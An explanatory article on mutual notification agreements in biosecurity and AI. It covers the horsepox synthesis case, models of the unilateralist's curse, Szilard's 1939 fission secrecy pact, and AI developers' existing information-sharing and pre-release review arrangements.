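# Mutual notification agreements in AI and biosecurity: announcing planned projects and collecting objections

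## What a mutual notification agreement is and which problem it addresses

A mutual notification agreement is an arrangement among organisations, such as laboratories or companies, that could each start a risky project on their own. Members promise to tell one another about certain projects before starting them and to consider any objections. The idea matters mainly in the life sciences, where some experiments could make a pandemic more likely, and in artificial intelligence, where the worry is the training or release of very capable models. The organisation planning a project may well keep the final decision, but it hears from those who disagree before deciding.

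### The horsepox synthesis

Horsepox is a virus that does not infect humans and may be extinct in nature. It is a close relative of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated it. In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce, at the University of Alberta, built live horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered by mail. Tonix, a pharmaceutical company in New York, paid for the work. An account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) describes it as primarily a proof of concept. Evans, Noyce and Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, published the method in the journal *PLOS ONE* in January 2018. A method for assembling horsepox could also be used to assemble variola, which only two laboratories in the world are permitted to hold.

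Most of what outsiders know about who heard of the experiment, and when, comes from NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). In 2014 Evans asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about a stored sample of natural horsepox. Staff told him how to apply for it, but he did not apply. In 2015 he sat on a WHO working group about DNA synthesis and smallpox, and noted on its conflict-of-interest form that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesising a pox virus. The virus existed by the summer of 2016. He did not tell the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, of which he was a member, until November 2016, in a talk added to the agenda at the last minute. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at his first meeting of the committee, called it "a unilateral act".

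Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, say that they had informed the WHO of their research interests beforehand. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, objects that nobody sought approval from the WHO's smallpox committee and that its members heard of the work only once it was complete. Both accounts can be true, because the 2015 disclosure went to a different WHO group on a conflict-of-interest form, and the people who read those forms check for conflicts of interest and do not judge the experiment.

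It was not really anyone else's job either. The WHO describes the committee's remit as research with live variola virus and the handling of variola DNA, which does not include horsepox. The university's biosafety officers approved the work, but biosafety traditionally means protecting laboratory staff and neighbours from infection, and Inglesby argues that the greatest risk lay in the published information. Evans thought that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of what the team was doing. The team commissioned a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at the team's request, but the virus had already been made by the time there was a paper to evaluate.

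So several outsiders wrote to the journal, urging it not to publish the paper. A review committee of about half a dozen people discussed the manuscript by email for a couple of weeks and unanimously backed publication. Ron Atlas, who served on the committee, told NPR that he saw the letters only a few days before the paper came out. He also doubted that they would have changed his mind.

Whether the experiment was a mistake is still disputed. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz, in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), called it "all risk and no reward" because the techniques apply directly to variola and the United States already stockpiles a smallpox vaccine without the heart complications that a horsepox vaccine would supposedly avoid. Noyce and Evans answer that talented scientists could extract the method from earlier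 publications anyway, that the work still takes rare skill and infrastructure, and that the same tools may yield vaccines and cancer treatments. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, agree that the work is difficult, which they think limits misuse by some kinds of actor. But *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a later history, says that many molecular biologists would be able to carry out the protocol.

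Nobody compared these estimates while the team could still have changed its plans, and there is some evidence that doing so would have changed them. Lederman told NPR that he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus had he known that a natural sample was available, which he learned only in February 2017. Evans had known since 2014 but judged the sample unsuitable, because some forgotten restriction on its use might have blocked a commercial vaccine. Lederman later came to see this concern as reasonable. An early exchange might therefore have led the team to use the natural virus, or to run the same experiment with a better reason for it.

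### The unilateralist's curse

A month after publication, Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the case was an instance of the "unilateralist's curse", in which research that ought to be left alone happens because one scientist out of a hundred goes ahead with it. The term comes from the philosophers Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*. They consider several actors who could each carry out some project, who all care only about the common good, and who each estimate independently whether the project would do more good than harm. Some estimates are too pessimistic and some too optimistic, though the average may be quite accurate. But the project happens as soon as one actor thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. The more actors there are, the worse this gets.

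Bidders at an auction face the same problem, since the winner is likely to be whoever most overestimated the value of the goods. The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is a historical example. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and Thomas Austin, a grazier who expected a few rabbits to do little harm, released some in 1859.

Nobody in this account is selfish, careless or biased, so the curse is an argument for sharing information rather than for finding better people. This also makes horsepox an imperfect example, because Tonix had a commercial stake, including the prospect of a transferable regulatory voucher that companies can sell for as much as hundreds of millions of dollars. We would also want to know that other laboratories had considered the synthesis and declined before calling it a case of the curse. The journals fit the pattern better.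 A couple of them rejected the manuscript, at least one with a remark about biosecurity, before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. Inglesby observes that a paper needs only one willing journal to be published.

Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Galileo would have stopped if he had deferred to the judgement of those around him. They reply partly that successes are easier to remember than failures, and partly that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that the unilateralist's curse happened to push them in the right direction. If so, countering the curse would help only where that deference has faded, which they think plausible for modern science, which rewards originality and priority. This seems right, but it means the case for an agreement depends on the field, because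 another round of objections could make things worse where researchers are already too timid.

### The parts of an agreement

If the laboratories able to build large viruses and the companies that fund them had signed a mutual notification agreement in 2014, what would it have contained?

These laboratories and companies would have been its members. The agreement does not bind holdouts, the actors who could carry out the project but have not joined. It is also not obvious that only capable actors should belong. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such a group leaves out the people whom the project would affect, as well as those who long ago judged it a bad idea and so never acquired the means to do it. Leaving out this second group biases the remaining members towards going ahead.

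The trigger is the test that decides whether a project needs a notice. A trigger covering "synthesis of any virus closely related to variola" would have caught the horsepox project, while one limited to "work with live variola virus" would have missed it. In biology, the natural target is dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Because that includes a great deal of ordinary science, the US National Institutes of Health use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, which covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply, with broad consequences for public health and safety (quoted in Smith and Sandbrink, 2022, *Biosecurity in an age of open science*).

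The notice is the statement that a member sends before starting a project. Evans's notice would have set out what Evans meant to build, who was paying, and why. The purpose matters because readers can only propose a safer route to a purpose they know about. A case study in Pandora Report (2024) lists three purposes: to show that such a synthesis was possible, to create a virus that attacks cancer cells, and to make a candidate smallpox vaccine. The CDC's sample might have served for the vaccine. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, suggests that the team could have advanced synthesis techniques more generally by assembling a virus of similar size with no especially deadly relative. No substitute would have shown that a relative of smallpox could be made from scratch, but Inglesby rejects that purpose outright because it amounts to creating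 a new risk to show that the risk exists.

A notice can create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Esvelt regards the publicity around horsepox as a textbook case, because specialists already knew that large viruses could be made and the news coverage explained it to everyone else. A notice spreads such information even earlier, so members have to decide who receives it and in how much detail. They have to decide the same for replies. Smith and Sandbrink warn that an argument against doing an experiment may itself be risky if it shows how someone could misuse the results.

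After the notice, the others have a fixed reply period in which to answer. An agreement may add a standstill, a duty not to start until that period or any consultation is over. The replies should include dissenting risk assessments, not just expressions of unease. A dissenting risk assessment is a reasoned estimate of the project's risk that contradicts the planners' own. In the horsepox case, there was disagreement that could have formed the basis for one. Grant McFadden, who chaired the journal's review committee, thought the technical advance fairly minor, while Endy found things in the paper that he would not have known how to do, but he said so to a reporter after publication.

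Finally, the members must agree on what follows an objection. Under the weakest rule, the notifier only has to read it. A stronger rule would require a written answer, or send the dispute to an independent panel or a vote. The strongest rule would let any one member veto the project, but this would reverse the curse. Bostrom and colleagues show that when each member of a group can block a project alone, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and good projects are blocked too often.

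### What it is not

Unlike an incident report, which helps others learn from something that has already gone wrong, a notice describes a project that is still a plan and may never have a fault to report.

Under a licensing system, an authority decides whether a project may go ahead. For example, researchers at the two official repositories of live smallpox virus need the WHO committee's permission to work with it. A notification agreement creates no such authority, which makes it weaker but also possible where no authority exists. National licensing does not remove the unilateralist's curse between countries, because the country with the most optimistic view of a project will be the one that permits it. Under a moratorium, nobody proceeds, whatever the merits of a particular project, whereas members of a notification agreement can go ahead once they have given notice and dealt with the replies.

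### Three aims that pull apart

People who favour advance notice tend to want several things from it, and a design that suits one goal can be poor for another.

If the aim is to improve the notifier's own judgement, the notice should go out very early, before anyone has spent much money on the plan or become attached to it, and it should be detailed enough for a specialist to find flaws. A few well-chosen readers are enough, and their advice need not be binding. Such advice might inform a funder even when it tells the researcher nothing new. In the horsepox case, Evans already knew about the natural sample, but his funder did not.

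A notice meant to let others prepare goes to the people who will have to cope with the result, such as health agencies and the companies that sell synthetic DNA. They need to know what will become possible and roughly when, but they mostly don't need the method, and they don't have to reply. After the horsepox paper, the US government and gene-synthesis companies began to consider how to strengthen the screening of DNA orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. A notice in 2015 could have given them a head start of more than two years.

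Stopping a project is the most demanding aim an agreement can have. It requires a standstill, a rule for deciding between conflicting assessments, and a way to deal with anyone who carries on regardless. It is also the aim that researchers are most likely to resist. Noyce and Evans hold that attempts to oppose technological advances have failed for centuries, and would rather regulate the products, as Canada does by making possession of variola a crime. That position is reasonable for stored viruses but less reassuring for published methods, which nobody can confiscate.

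### Who proposed which part

The parts of a mutual notification agreement come from different sources. Bostrom and colleagues made the case for shared deliberation among everyone able to act, but noted that the parties may not know of one another, that disclosure may itself be in dispute, and that disagreement often remains after a full exchange of facts. Esvelt proposed that scientists disclose their research plans to peers before the experiments, with confidential review of ideas too hazardous to share. Smith and Sandbrink proposed adding a biosecurity review to preregistration, in which researchers deposit a time-stamped study plan before a study begins. For AI, Haydn Belfield has proposed that developers provide information before they train a model. The works by Bostrom and colleagues, Esvelt, and Smith and Sandbrink contain most of these parts, but none of them sets out an agreement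 in which organisations able to carry out the same project notify one another, wait for dissenting assessments and answer them.

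## Estimating how many bad projects notice would stop

No working mutual notification agreement has results that anyone could count, so an estimate of what one would achieve has to come from a model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), the published version of the 2013 working paper that named the curse, provides one. The model omits most of the human behavior that would complicate a real agreement, but it can be used to compare an agreement with the alternatives and to see which assumptions the answer depends on.

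### The chance that at least one actor goes wrong

Suppose N actors could each carry out a project alone. The project has a true value V, which is positive if it would do more good than harm. Nobody knows V, but each actor has an estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x.

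If the project is bad, V is negative. An actor rightly leaves it alone as long as the error is smaller than −V, which happens with probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N actors leave it alone is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore:

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and V = −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error. Then F(1) is 0.841, and each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With five actors, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.841^5, or about 58%. (Bostrom and colleagues write that four actors are enough to pass 50%, but the figure for four is 49.9%.) With ten actors the chance is 82%, and with twenty, 97%. The chance keeps rising towards certainty unless there is some limit to how large anyone's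 error can be.

The result depends on how large V is compared with the errors. At V = −2 the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead falls to 11%, and at V = −3 it is below 1%. So an agreement can make little difference when a project is plainly terrible, but a large one when the harm is no larger than the spread of informed opinion about it. That harm can still be enormous, because when competent people disagree widely about whether an experiment could help to start a pandemic, the typical error is enormous too.

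### Pooling, voting and vetoes

The same assumptions give the following results for five actors under different rules.

| Rule | Bad project (V = −1) goes ahead | Good project (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor decides alone | 58% | nearly 100% |
| One named actor decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1.3% | 99% |
| Any actor may veto | 0.01% | 42% |

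Pooling works well because errors cancel. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so it is very unlikely to be a whole unit too high. A majority vote works almost as well, since a bad project goes ahead only if at least three of the five actors are mistaken. Even leaving the decision to one arbitrary actor is much better than letting any of the five go ahead alone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest actor decide, though they don't expect the idea to be widely adopted.

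The veto almost eliminates bad projects, but it also blocks 58% of good ones. Bostrom and colleagues call this reversed curse the "spoiler" case. They illustrate it with the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel will release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes there reflect national interest, but others may reflect an honest and unusually pessimistic estimate of what the resolution would do.

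Real projects vary in value, so suppose that instead of all being worth −1 or +1, their values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, as Bostrom and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper. Then about 67% of bad projects go ahead when five actors each decide alone, and about 13% when they act on their average estimate. On these assumptions, full pooling would stop four out of five of the bad projects that would otherwise happen. It would also stop about 13% of good projects, compared with less than 1% when everyone decides alone, but most of those would be barely worth doing.

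A duty to give notice does not guarantee anything close to full pooling, because the notifier may read the replies and barely change its estimate. If each of the five actors moves only halfway from its own estimate to the group's average, the chance that at least one carries out the V = −1 project is about 20%, compared with 58% with no pooling and 1.3% with full pooling. How much members revise their estimates therefore matters about as much as whether they send notices.

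Objections can also catch mistakes, even if no one defers to anyone else. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about organisations that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, gives the example of ten organisations that each misjudge a difficult decision 10% of the time. The chance that none of them makes the mistake is about 35%. If critics inside and outside each organisation reduced its error rate to 3%, the chance would be about 74%. These error rates are invented for illustration, but small improvements in individual judgement add up when a single failure is enough to cause harm.

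The essay also points out that some projects need a small coalition. If the V = −1 project needed any two of the five actors to launch it, it would go ahead about 18% of the time. The horsepox project was perhaps closer to this case, since it needed a laboratory, a company willing to pay and a journal willing to publish.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Experts in one field read the same papers and often share teachers and funders, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between any two actors' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of five wrongly goes ahead alone falls from 58% to about 41%, because their errors tend to coincide. But the chance of error after pooling rises from 1.3% to about 10%, because the average of the five errors now has a standard deviation of 0.77.

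Adding more members of the same kind hardly helps, because with this correlation even an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 8% of the time. Adding a member whose errors have different causes helps more, which is a reason to ask for assessments from people outside the project's discipline.

Shared optimism is worse still. As Bostrom and colleagues note in the 2013 version, if the typical estimate is too high, even a single actor is likely to go ahead with a bad project. This problem doesn't depend on the number of actors, and averaging their estimates doesn't correct it, because if all the estimates are too high, the average is too.

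### Holdouts and the fission secret

If three of the five actors join an agreement and pool their estimates while two holdouts decide alone, the chance that somebody goes ahead with the V = −1 project is about 32%. The holdouts would produce a 29% chance even if the members never did anything, so better deliberation among the members can reduce the overall chance very little. Recruiting one of the holdouts would lower it to about 18%. A holdout who received the notices and took the members' estimates seriously would also help, even without signing the agreement.

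In 1939, researchers had just discovered that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. If the split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject, but he ran into a holdout. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history, reconstructs what happened from the participants' papers and from interviews.

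In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the question. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that nothing should be published if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. His request in the surviving letters is much weaker. Szilard called his letter "merely a precaution", said that the Americans had reached no definite conclusions, and promised a cable if they did. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

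Fermi and Szilard had by then found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to go along with most of his colleagues, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold back its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proper proposal to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual to secure their claim to priority, but the journals would delay publication until it was certain to do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

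Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because a news service had already told the American press about neutrons from uranium in February. Szilard answered that the report concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron. Joliot cabled back that he favoured publishing. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, the key number for a chain reaction. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers were published too.

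In a letter of 19 April, Joliot agreed with the principle of a pact but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory capable of taking up the question. His only stated reasons for refusing were the existing publications and press reports. Weart adds several more, drawing partly on team members' later recollections. Joliot believed in open science. The team feared that rivals would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, had only two refugees behind it, and they expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway.

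Some of these reasons were sound, but at least one rested on a mistake. The French, like Fermi, believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to measure the neutrons. According to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. So neither side learned N, the most basic quantity in the model, from the exchange.

The 32% figure also makes an agreement look more effective than it would be, because it assumes that members keep acting on their pooled estimate after others refuse to join. In 1939 one refusal ended the whole arrangement. Szilard wanted to continue, arguing that Joliot would eventually have to join because the Americans could read his results while he couldn't read theirs. Fermi saw no point in continuing once the main fact was public.

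Publication was less clearly a bad project than Szilard's fears suggest. The French estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to warn their governments, and Weart regards the failure of the pact as disastrous. But he also notes that the French, Bohr and Fermi were right that nobody could build the kind of bomb they then had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Their mistake was not foreseeing other designs.

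A later attempt worked better. In the spring of 1940 Pegram asked Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. He did this without government help, and within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The plan fell well short of what Joliot had demanded, because it covered only one country. Still, German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable, and throughout the war they were short of the much rarer material they chose instead. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Partial coverage may therefore be worth having, since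 holdouts can't necessarily reproduce everything that members withhold. But physicists accepted Breit's plan as France was falling to the German army, and one of them wrote that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

### What to do without an agreement

Bostrom and colleagues propose a general rule, the principle of conformity. Someone acting for the common good who could start or block a project alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow this rule.

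Collective deliberation means sharing data and reasoning in the hope that the disagreement goes away. This is the part that a notification agreement organises.

Meta-rationality, as they call it, works even between actors who cannot communicate. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the goods seem to be worth, because winning is itself evidence of having overestimated them. Similarly, an actor's decision to go ahead makes a difference only if everybody else has declined, so the actor should ask what the project is probably worth given that they have. If all actors use the same cut-off, and project values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best cut-off is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Each of four isolated actors should therefore go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value is above zero by at least the size of a typical error. At V = −1, this lowers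 the chance that at least one of the four wrongly goes ahead from 50% to about 9%, while a project with V = +1 still happens about 94% of the time. This is an easy precaution for an organisation that has no agreement to join or cannot safely describe its project to anyone.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay that applies a game-theoretic model of jury voting, argues that perfectly rational altruists would never simply follow their own impressions, because each would notice that their decision matters only when all the others have held back. But if everyone always held back, their restraint would carry no information, and each actor would again have reason to trust their own impression. Each actor with a favourable impression should therefore go ahead only some of the time. In the essay's example, fifteen scientists have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and mistakes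 in either direction are equally costly. Each scientist with a favourable impression should then publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper would come out about 99% of the time if everyone followed their impressions, about 43% if they used this strategy, and under 2% if they shared their impressions and took a majority vote.

People are probably less careful than that. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and laypeople. Participants often imposed a risky event on everyone when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even where others might have known more. They acted too often overall, but they also avoided being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were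 high.

Those are roughly the conditions in which someone would propose a notification agreement, so the 58% figure may overstate how often a handful of careful laboratories would go wrong by themselves. Notice could also make matters worse if a laboratory that has consulted its peers feels it will no longer bear the blame alone. The experiments don't settle whether this happens, but the risk is a good reason for an agreement to leave responsibility clearly with the notifier.

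The last approach is moral deference, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The actor keeps its own opinion but lets the group decide, for example by obeying an existing institution or the result of a vote. Where a vote is impossible, the actor can guess how one would go and act accordingly. This helps even if people overestimate how many others agree with them, as long as the most enthusiastic realise they are unusual. If the actor sends a notice, it can use the actual replies instead of guessing.

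### Would more conformity have been good?

Bostrom and colleagues take the objection about mavericks seriously, and the 2013 version of their paper gives it more space than the published one. In the 2013 version, they suggest that unilateral action may have turned out well because past societies were too deferential or because of luck. They argue that luck could explain even centuries of successes, because the successes all depended on science and innovation being beneficial on the whole and so were not separate bets. If luck is the right explanation, we should adopt the principle now, without first asking whether people are still too deferential.

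*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. The essay argues that such people still face the same obstacles, because people conform by reflex, groups punish dissenters, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. It also argues that where real caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the dangers are already well known and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. It concludes that those who want to stop a project should argue from specific harms.

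The list does not prove much, because it contains only cases that turned out well. Several also fall outside the model, which assumes that everyone wants the same thing. The people who enforced slavery had different goals from Tubman, not just a different estimate. A reader's comment below the essay makes a similar point about Galileo and the Church. But the demand for specific harms seems right, and a notification agreement can meet it by requiring the other parties to say what they think will go wrong, without requiring a laboratory to defer because it is outnumbered. Another reader suggests thinking unilaterally and acting multilaterally, which fits the mathematics well, since estimates are worth pooling only if people formed them independently.

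Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks how often it matters. His example is a researcher who uses a computer to find a promising malaria drug but also sees signs of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages to catch such problems. Similarly, a market economy benefits from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection: when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, and when a technology is too new to have been regulated well. His example of the first is experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, and he expects future artificial intelligence to combine all three.

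This objection is probably the most useful one for someone drafting an agreement. If a later check would catch the mistake, notice adds little besides delay. The calculations above apply to projects whose first step is hard to undo, such as publishing a method or releasing an organism.

Whistleblowers are a more awkward case. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, so a vote among them would have gone against him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. That works for an imaginary vote, but nobody can consult the public about a secret without giving it away. The 2013 version also raises a broader worry, that the principle makes powerful groups, such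 as a cartel of mafia bosses, better at coordinating, which society does not always want. An agreement can avoid the worst of this by covering only organisations' projects and not disclosures by their employees. Otherwise members could use the duty of notice to find out who was about to expose them.

### Self-interest, rivalry and strategic objections

Every actor in the model wants what is best for everyone. If each also expected a private gain from going ahead, half the size of a typical error in its estimate, the chance that at least one of five carries out the V = −1 project would rise from 58% to 84%. Pooling would lower it only to 13%, even if all five reported their estimates honestly, because averaging reduces the errors but not the private gain. The same is true of people's attachment to their own ideas, unless the others are free of it.

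In the model, a project's value does not depend on who carries it out, but Joliot's team cared a good deal about who published first. Actors who believe a rival will go ahead anyway may not stop even if they estimate the harm correctly, so they need reasons to comply as well as better information.

The replies may be strategic too. A company that wants to slow down a competitor can object to a good project or exaggerate a real concern. Suppose a project has V = +1 and one of five members reports an estimate five units too low. If the group acts on the average, the chance that the project goes ahead drops from 99% to 50%. Under majority vote, one member who always votes no lowers the chance only from 97% to 88%. Averaging is the best rule when everyone is honest, but it is one of the easiest to manipulate, so the reasoning behind an objection deserves more weight than the number.

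## Checking what AI developers already announce in advance

Anyone drafting a mutual notification agreement for AI companies needs to know what the companies already tell one another and their governments, because an existing channel might be able to carry the notices, and companies will resent a new duty that repeats an old one. As of early December 2026, frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability) share some information about dangers they have already found. Several of the largest have also agreed to a voluntary process for showing nearly finished models to the US government. But none of the arrangements in this table requires a developer to tell its rivals about a planned training run and hear their objections before starting.

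| Arrangement | Who tells whom, and when | Covers planned projects? | Reaches other developers? | Invites objections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Members tell one another about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, on a continuing basis | No | Members only | No |
| US review framework (June to August 2026) | Developers may show a model to the government up to 30 days before release | Planned releases, not planned training | No | From the government only |
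| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Outside evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's | Evaluators may see plans | No | From the evaluators only |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Companies answer to their own auditors and boards, during training and deployment | No duty to announce plans in the published summaries | Signatories meet regularly | From auditors and boards only |
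| Anthropic's training delay (November 2026) | Anthropic told the public at least a month before the new start date | Yes, one training run | Yes | No |
| Amodei's proposed US law (November 2026) | Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model | Yes | No | The government could block a project |

### What companies tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023, runs the main channel between companies. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the three categories it covers. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards. Threats cover attempts to steal or tamper with models, and clues about who is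 behind them. Capabilities of concern are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or acting autonomously.

A planned project fits none of these categories. The capabilities category comes closest, because a member that found an alarming ability halfway through a training run could tell the others. But it would be reporting a discovery rather than a plan, and it would already have spent much of the project's money.

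The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, such as designing safety tests, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The list does not include judging whether another member should go ahead with a project. Suppose a member reveals that its newest model can plan cyberattacks. Another member could use that information to strengthen its own defences, but it is unclear whether the agreement would let it use the information to argue for delaying the model's successor.

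In principle, these gaps are easy to fill. Members could add planned training runs as a fourth category, add the assessment of one another's projects as a tenth use, and agree on a reply period. The Forum already has legal and technical arrangements for candid exchange that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. However, it designed them for safety findings, and training plans are much more commercially sensitive.

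Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the existing channel works. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but gives no examples. It also hopes to bring in other frontier companies and to explore sharing with governments. Bringing in more companies matters a good deal for a notification agreement, because the six members do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. If the Forum's members began exchanging notices, all four would be holdouts, and as in the model of five actors, a couple of holdouts can undo most of what the members achieve.

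The brief also usefully distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing, as the Forum uses the term, is a continuous, mutual exchange in which companies tell each other what they learn in anticipation of later risks, whether or not a particular event has occurred. Incident reporting begins with an event that meets a set definition, and the report usually goes one way, from a company to an authority that can require it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it. A notice of a planned project doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It goes to peers before anything has gone wrong, as shared information does, but it needs a precise trigger, as an incident report does.

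A drafter therefore faces the difficulties of both. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties or a loss of competitive advantage, or if sharing sets off a legal duty to report. They would also share less in notices if sending one automatically counted as an admission to a regulator. If the definition of a trigger is too broad, serious reports are hard to find among trivial ones, and if it is vague, each company will interpret it differently. The Forum adds that a body that receives reports may lack the capacity to act on them. One reviewer of the horsepox paper saw the letters of objection only a few days before publication, which suggests that an agreement should name the people who will read the notices and replies, and give them enough time.

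### What experts thought of notice in 2023

Before any of these arrangements existed, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts whether AI laboratories should notify one another. The survey covered laboratories that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and about half of them worked at such laboratories. Respondents rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Twenty questions were optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

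| What laboratories should do | Agree | Disagree | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before training | 94% | 6% | 1.6 | 51 |
| Share security information across the industry | 92% | 0% | 1.5 | 38 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 78% | 10% | 1.1 | 51 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 73% | 10% | 0.9 | 51 |
| Let other laboratories scrutinise powerful models before deployment | 59% | 15% | 0.7 | 39 |
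| Notify people a model will harm before deployment | 56% | 6% | 0.9 | 36 |
| Notify other laboratories before deployment | 42% | 13% | 0.4 | 38 |

Notifying other laboratories had the lowest mean score of all 50 practices, mostly because many respondents were undecided. Of the 38 people who answered, 16 agreed, five disagreed, 11 neither agreed nor disagreed and six didn't know, so about three-quarters of those who took a side were in favour. The researchers did not ask for reasons, but they suggest that some respondents may have thought the practice undesirable and others infeasible. Someone drafting a mutual notification agreement would need to respond to those two concerns quite differently.

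The favourable answers may also overstate support. Schuett and colleagues suspect that people agreed more readily because the statements were abstract. It is easier to support "notify other labs" than to support giving a competitor thirty days' warning of a launch.

Laboratory employees rated notifying other laboratories at 0.7 on average and notifying a government at 0.5. Respondents from civil society (think tanks and nonprofit organisations) rated these at 0.0 and 1.0 respectively. None of the differences between sectors is statistically significant, and the groups were tiny, so this may be noise. If it isn't, outsiders could see an agreement that companies find comfortable as rivals making private arrangements, and a drafter would have reason to let somebody outside the industry see the notices.

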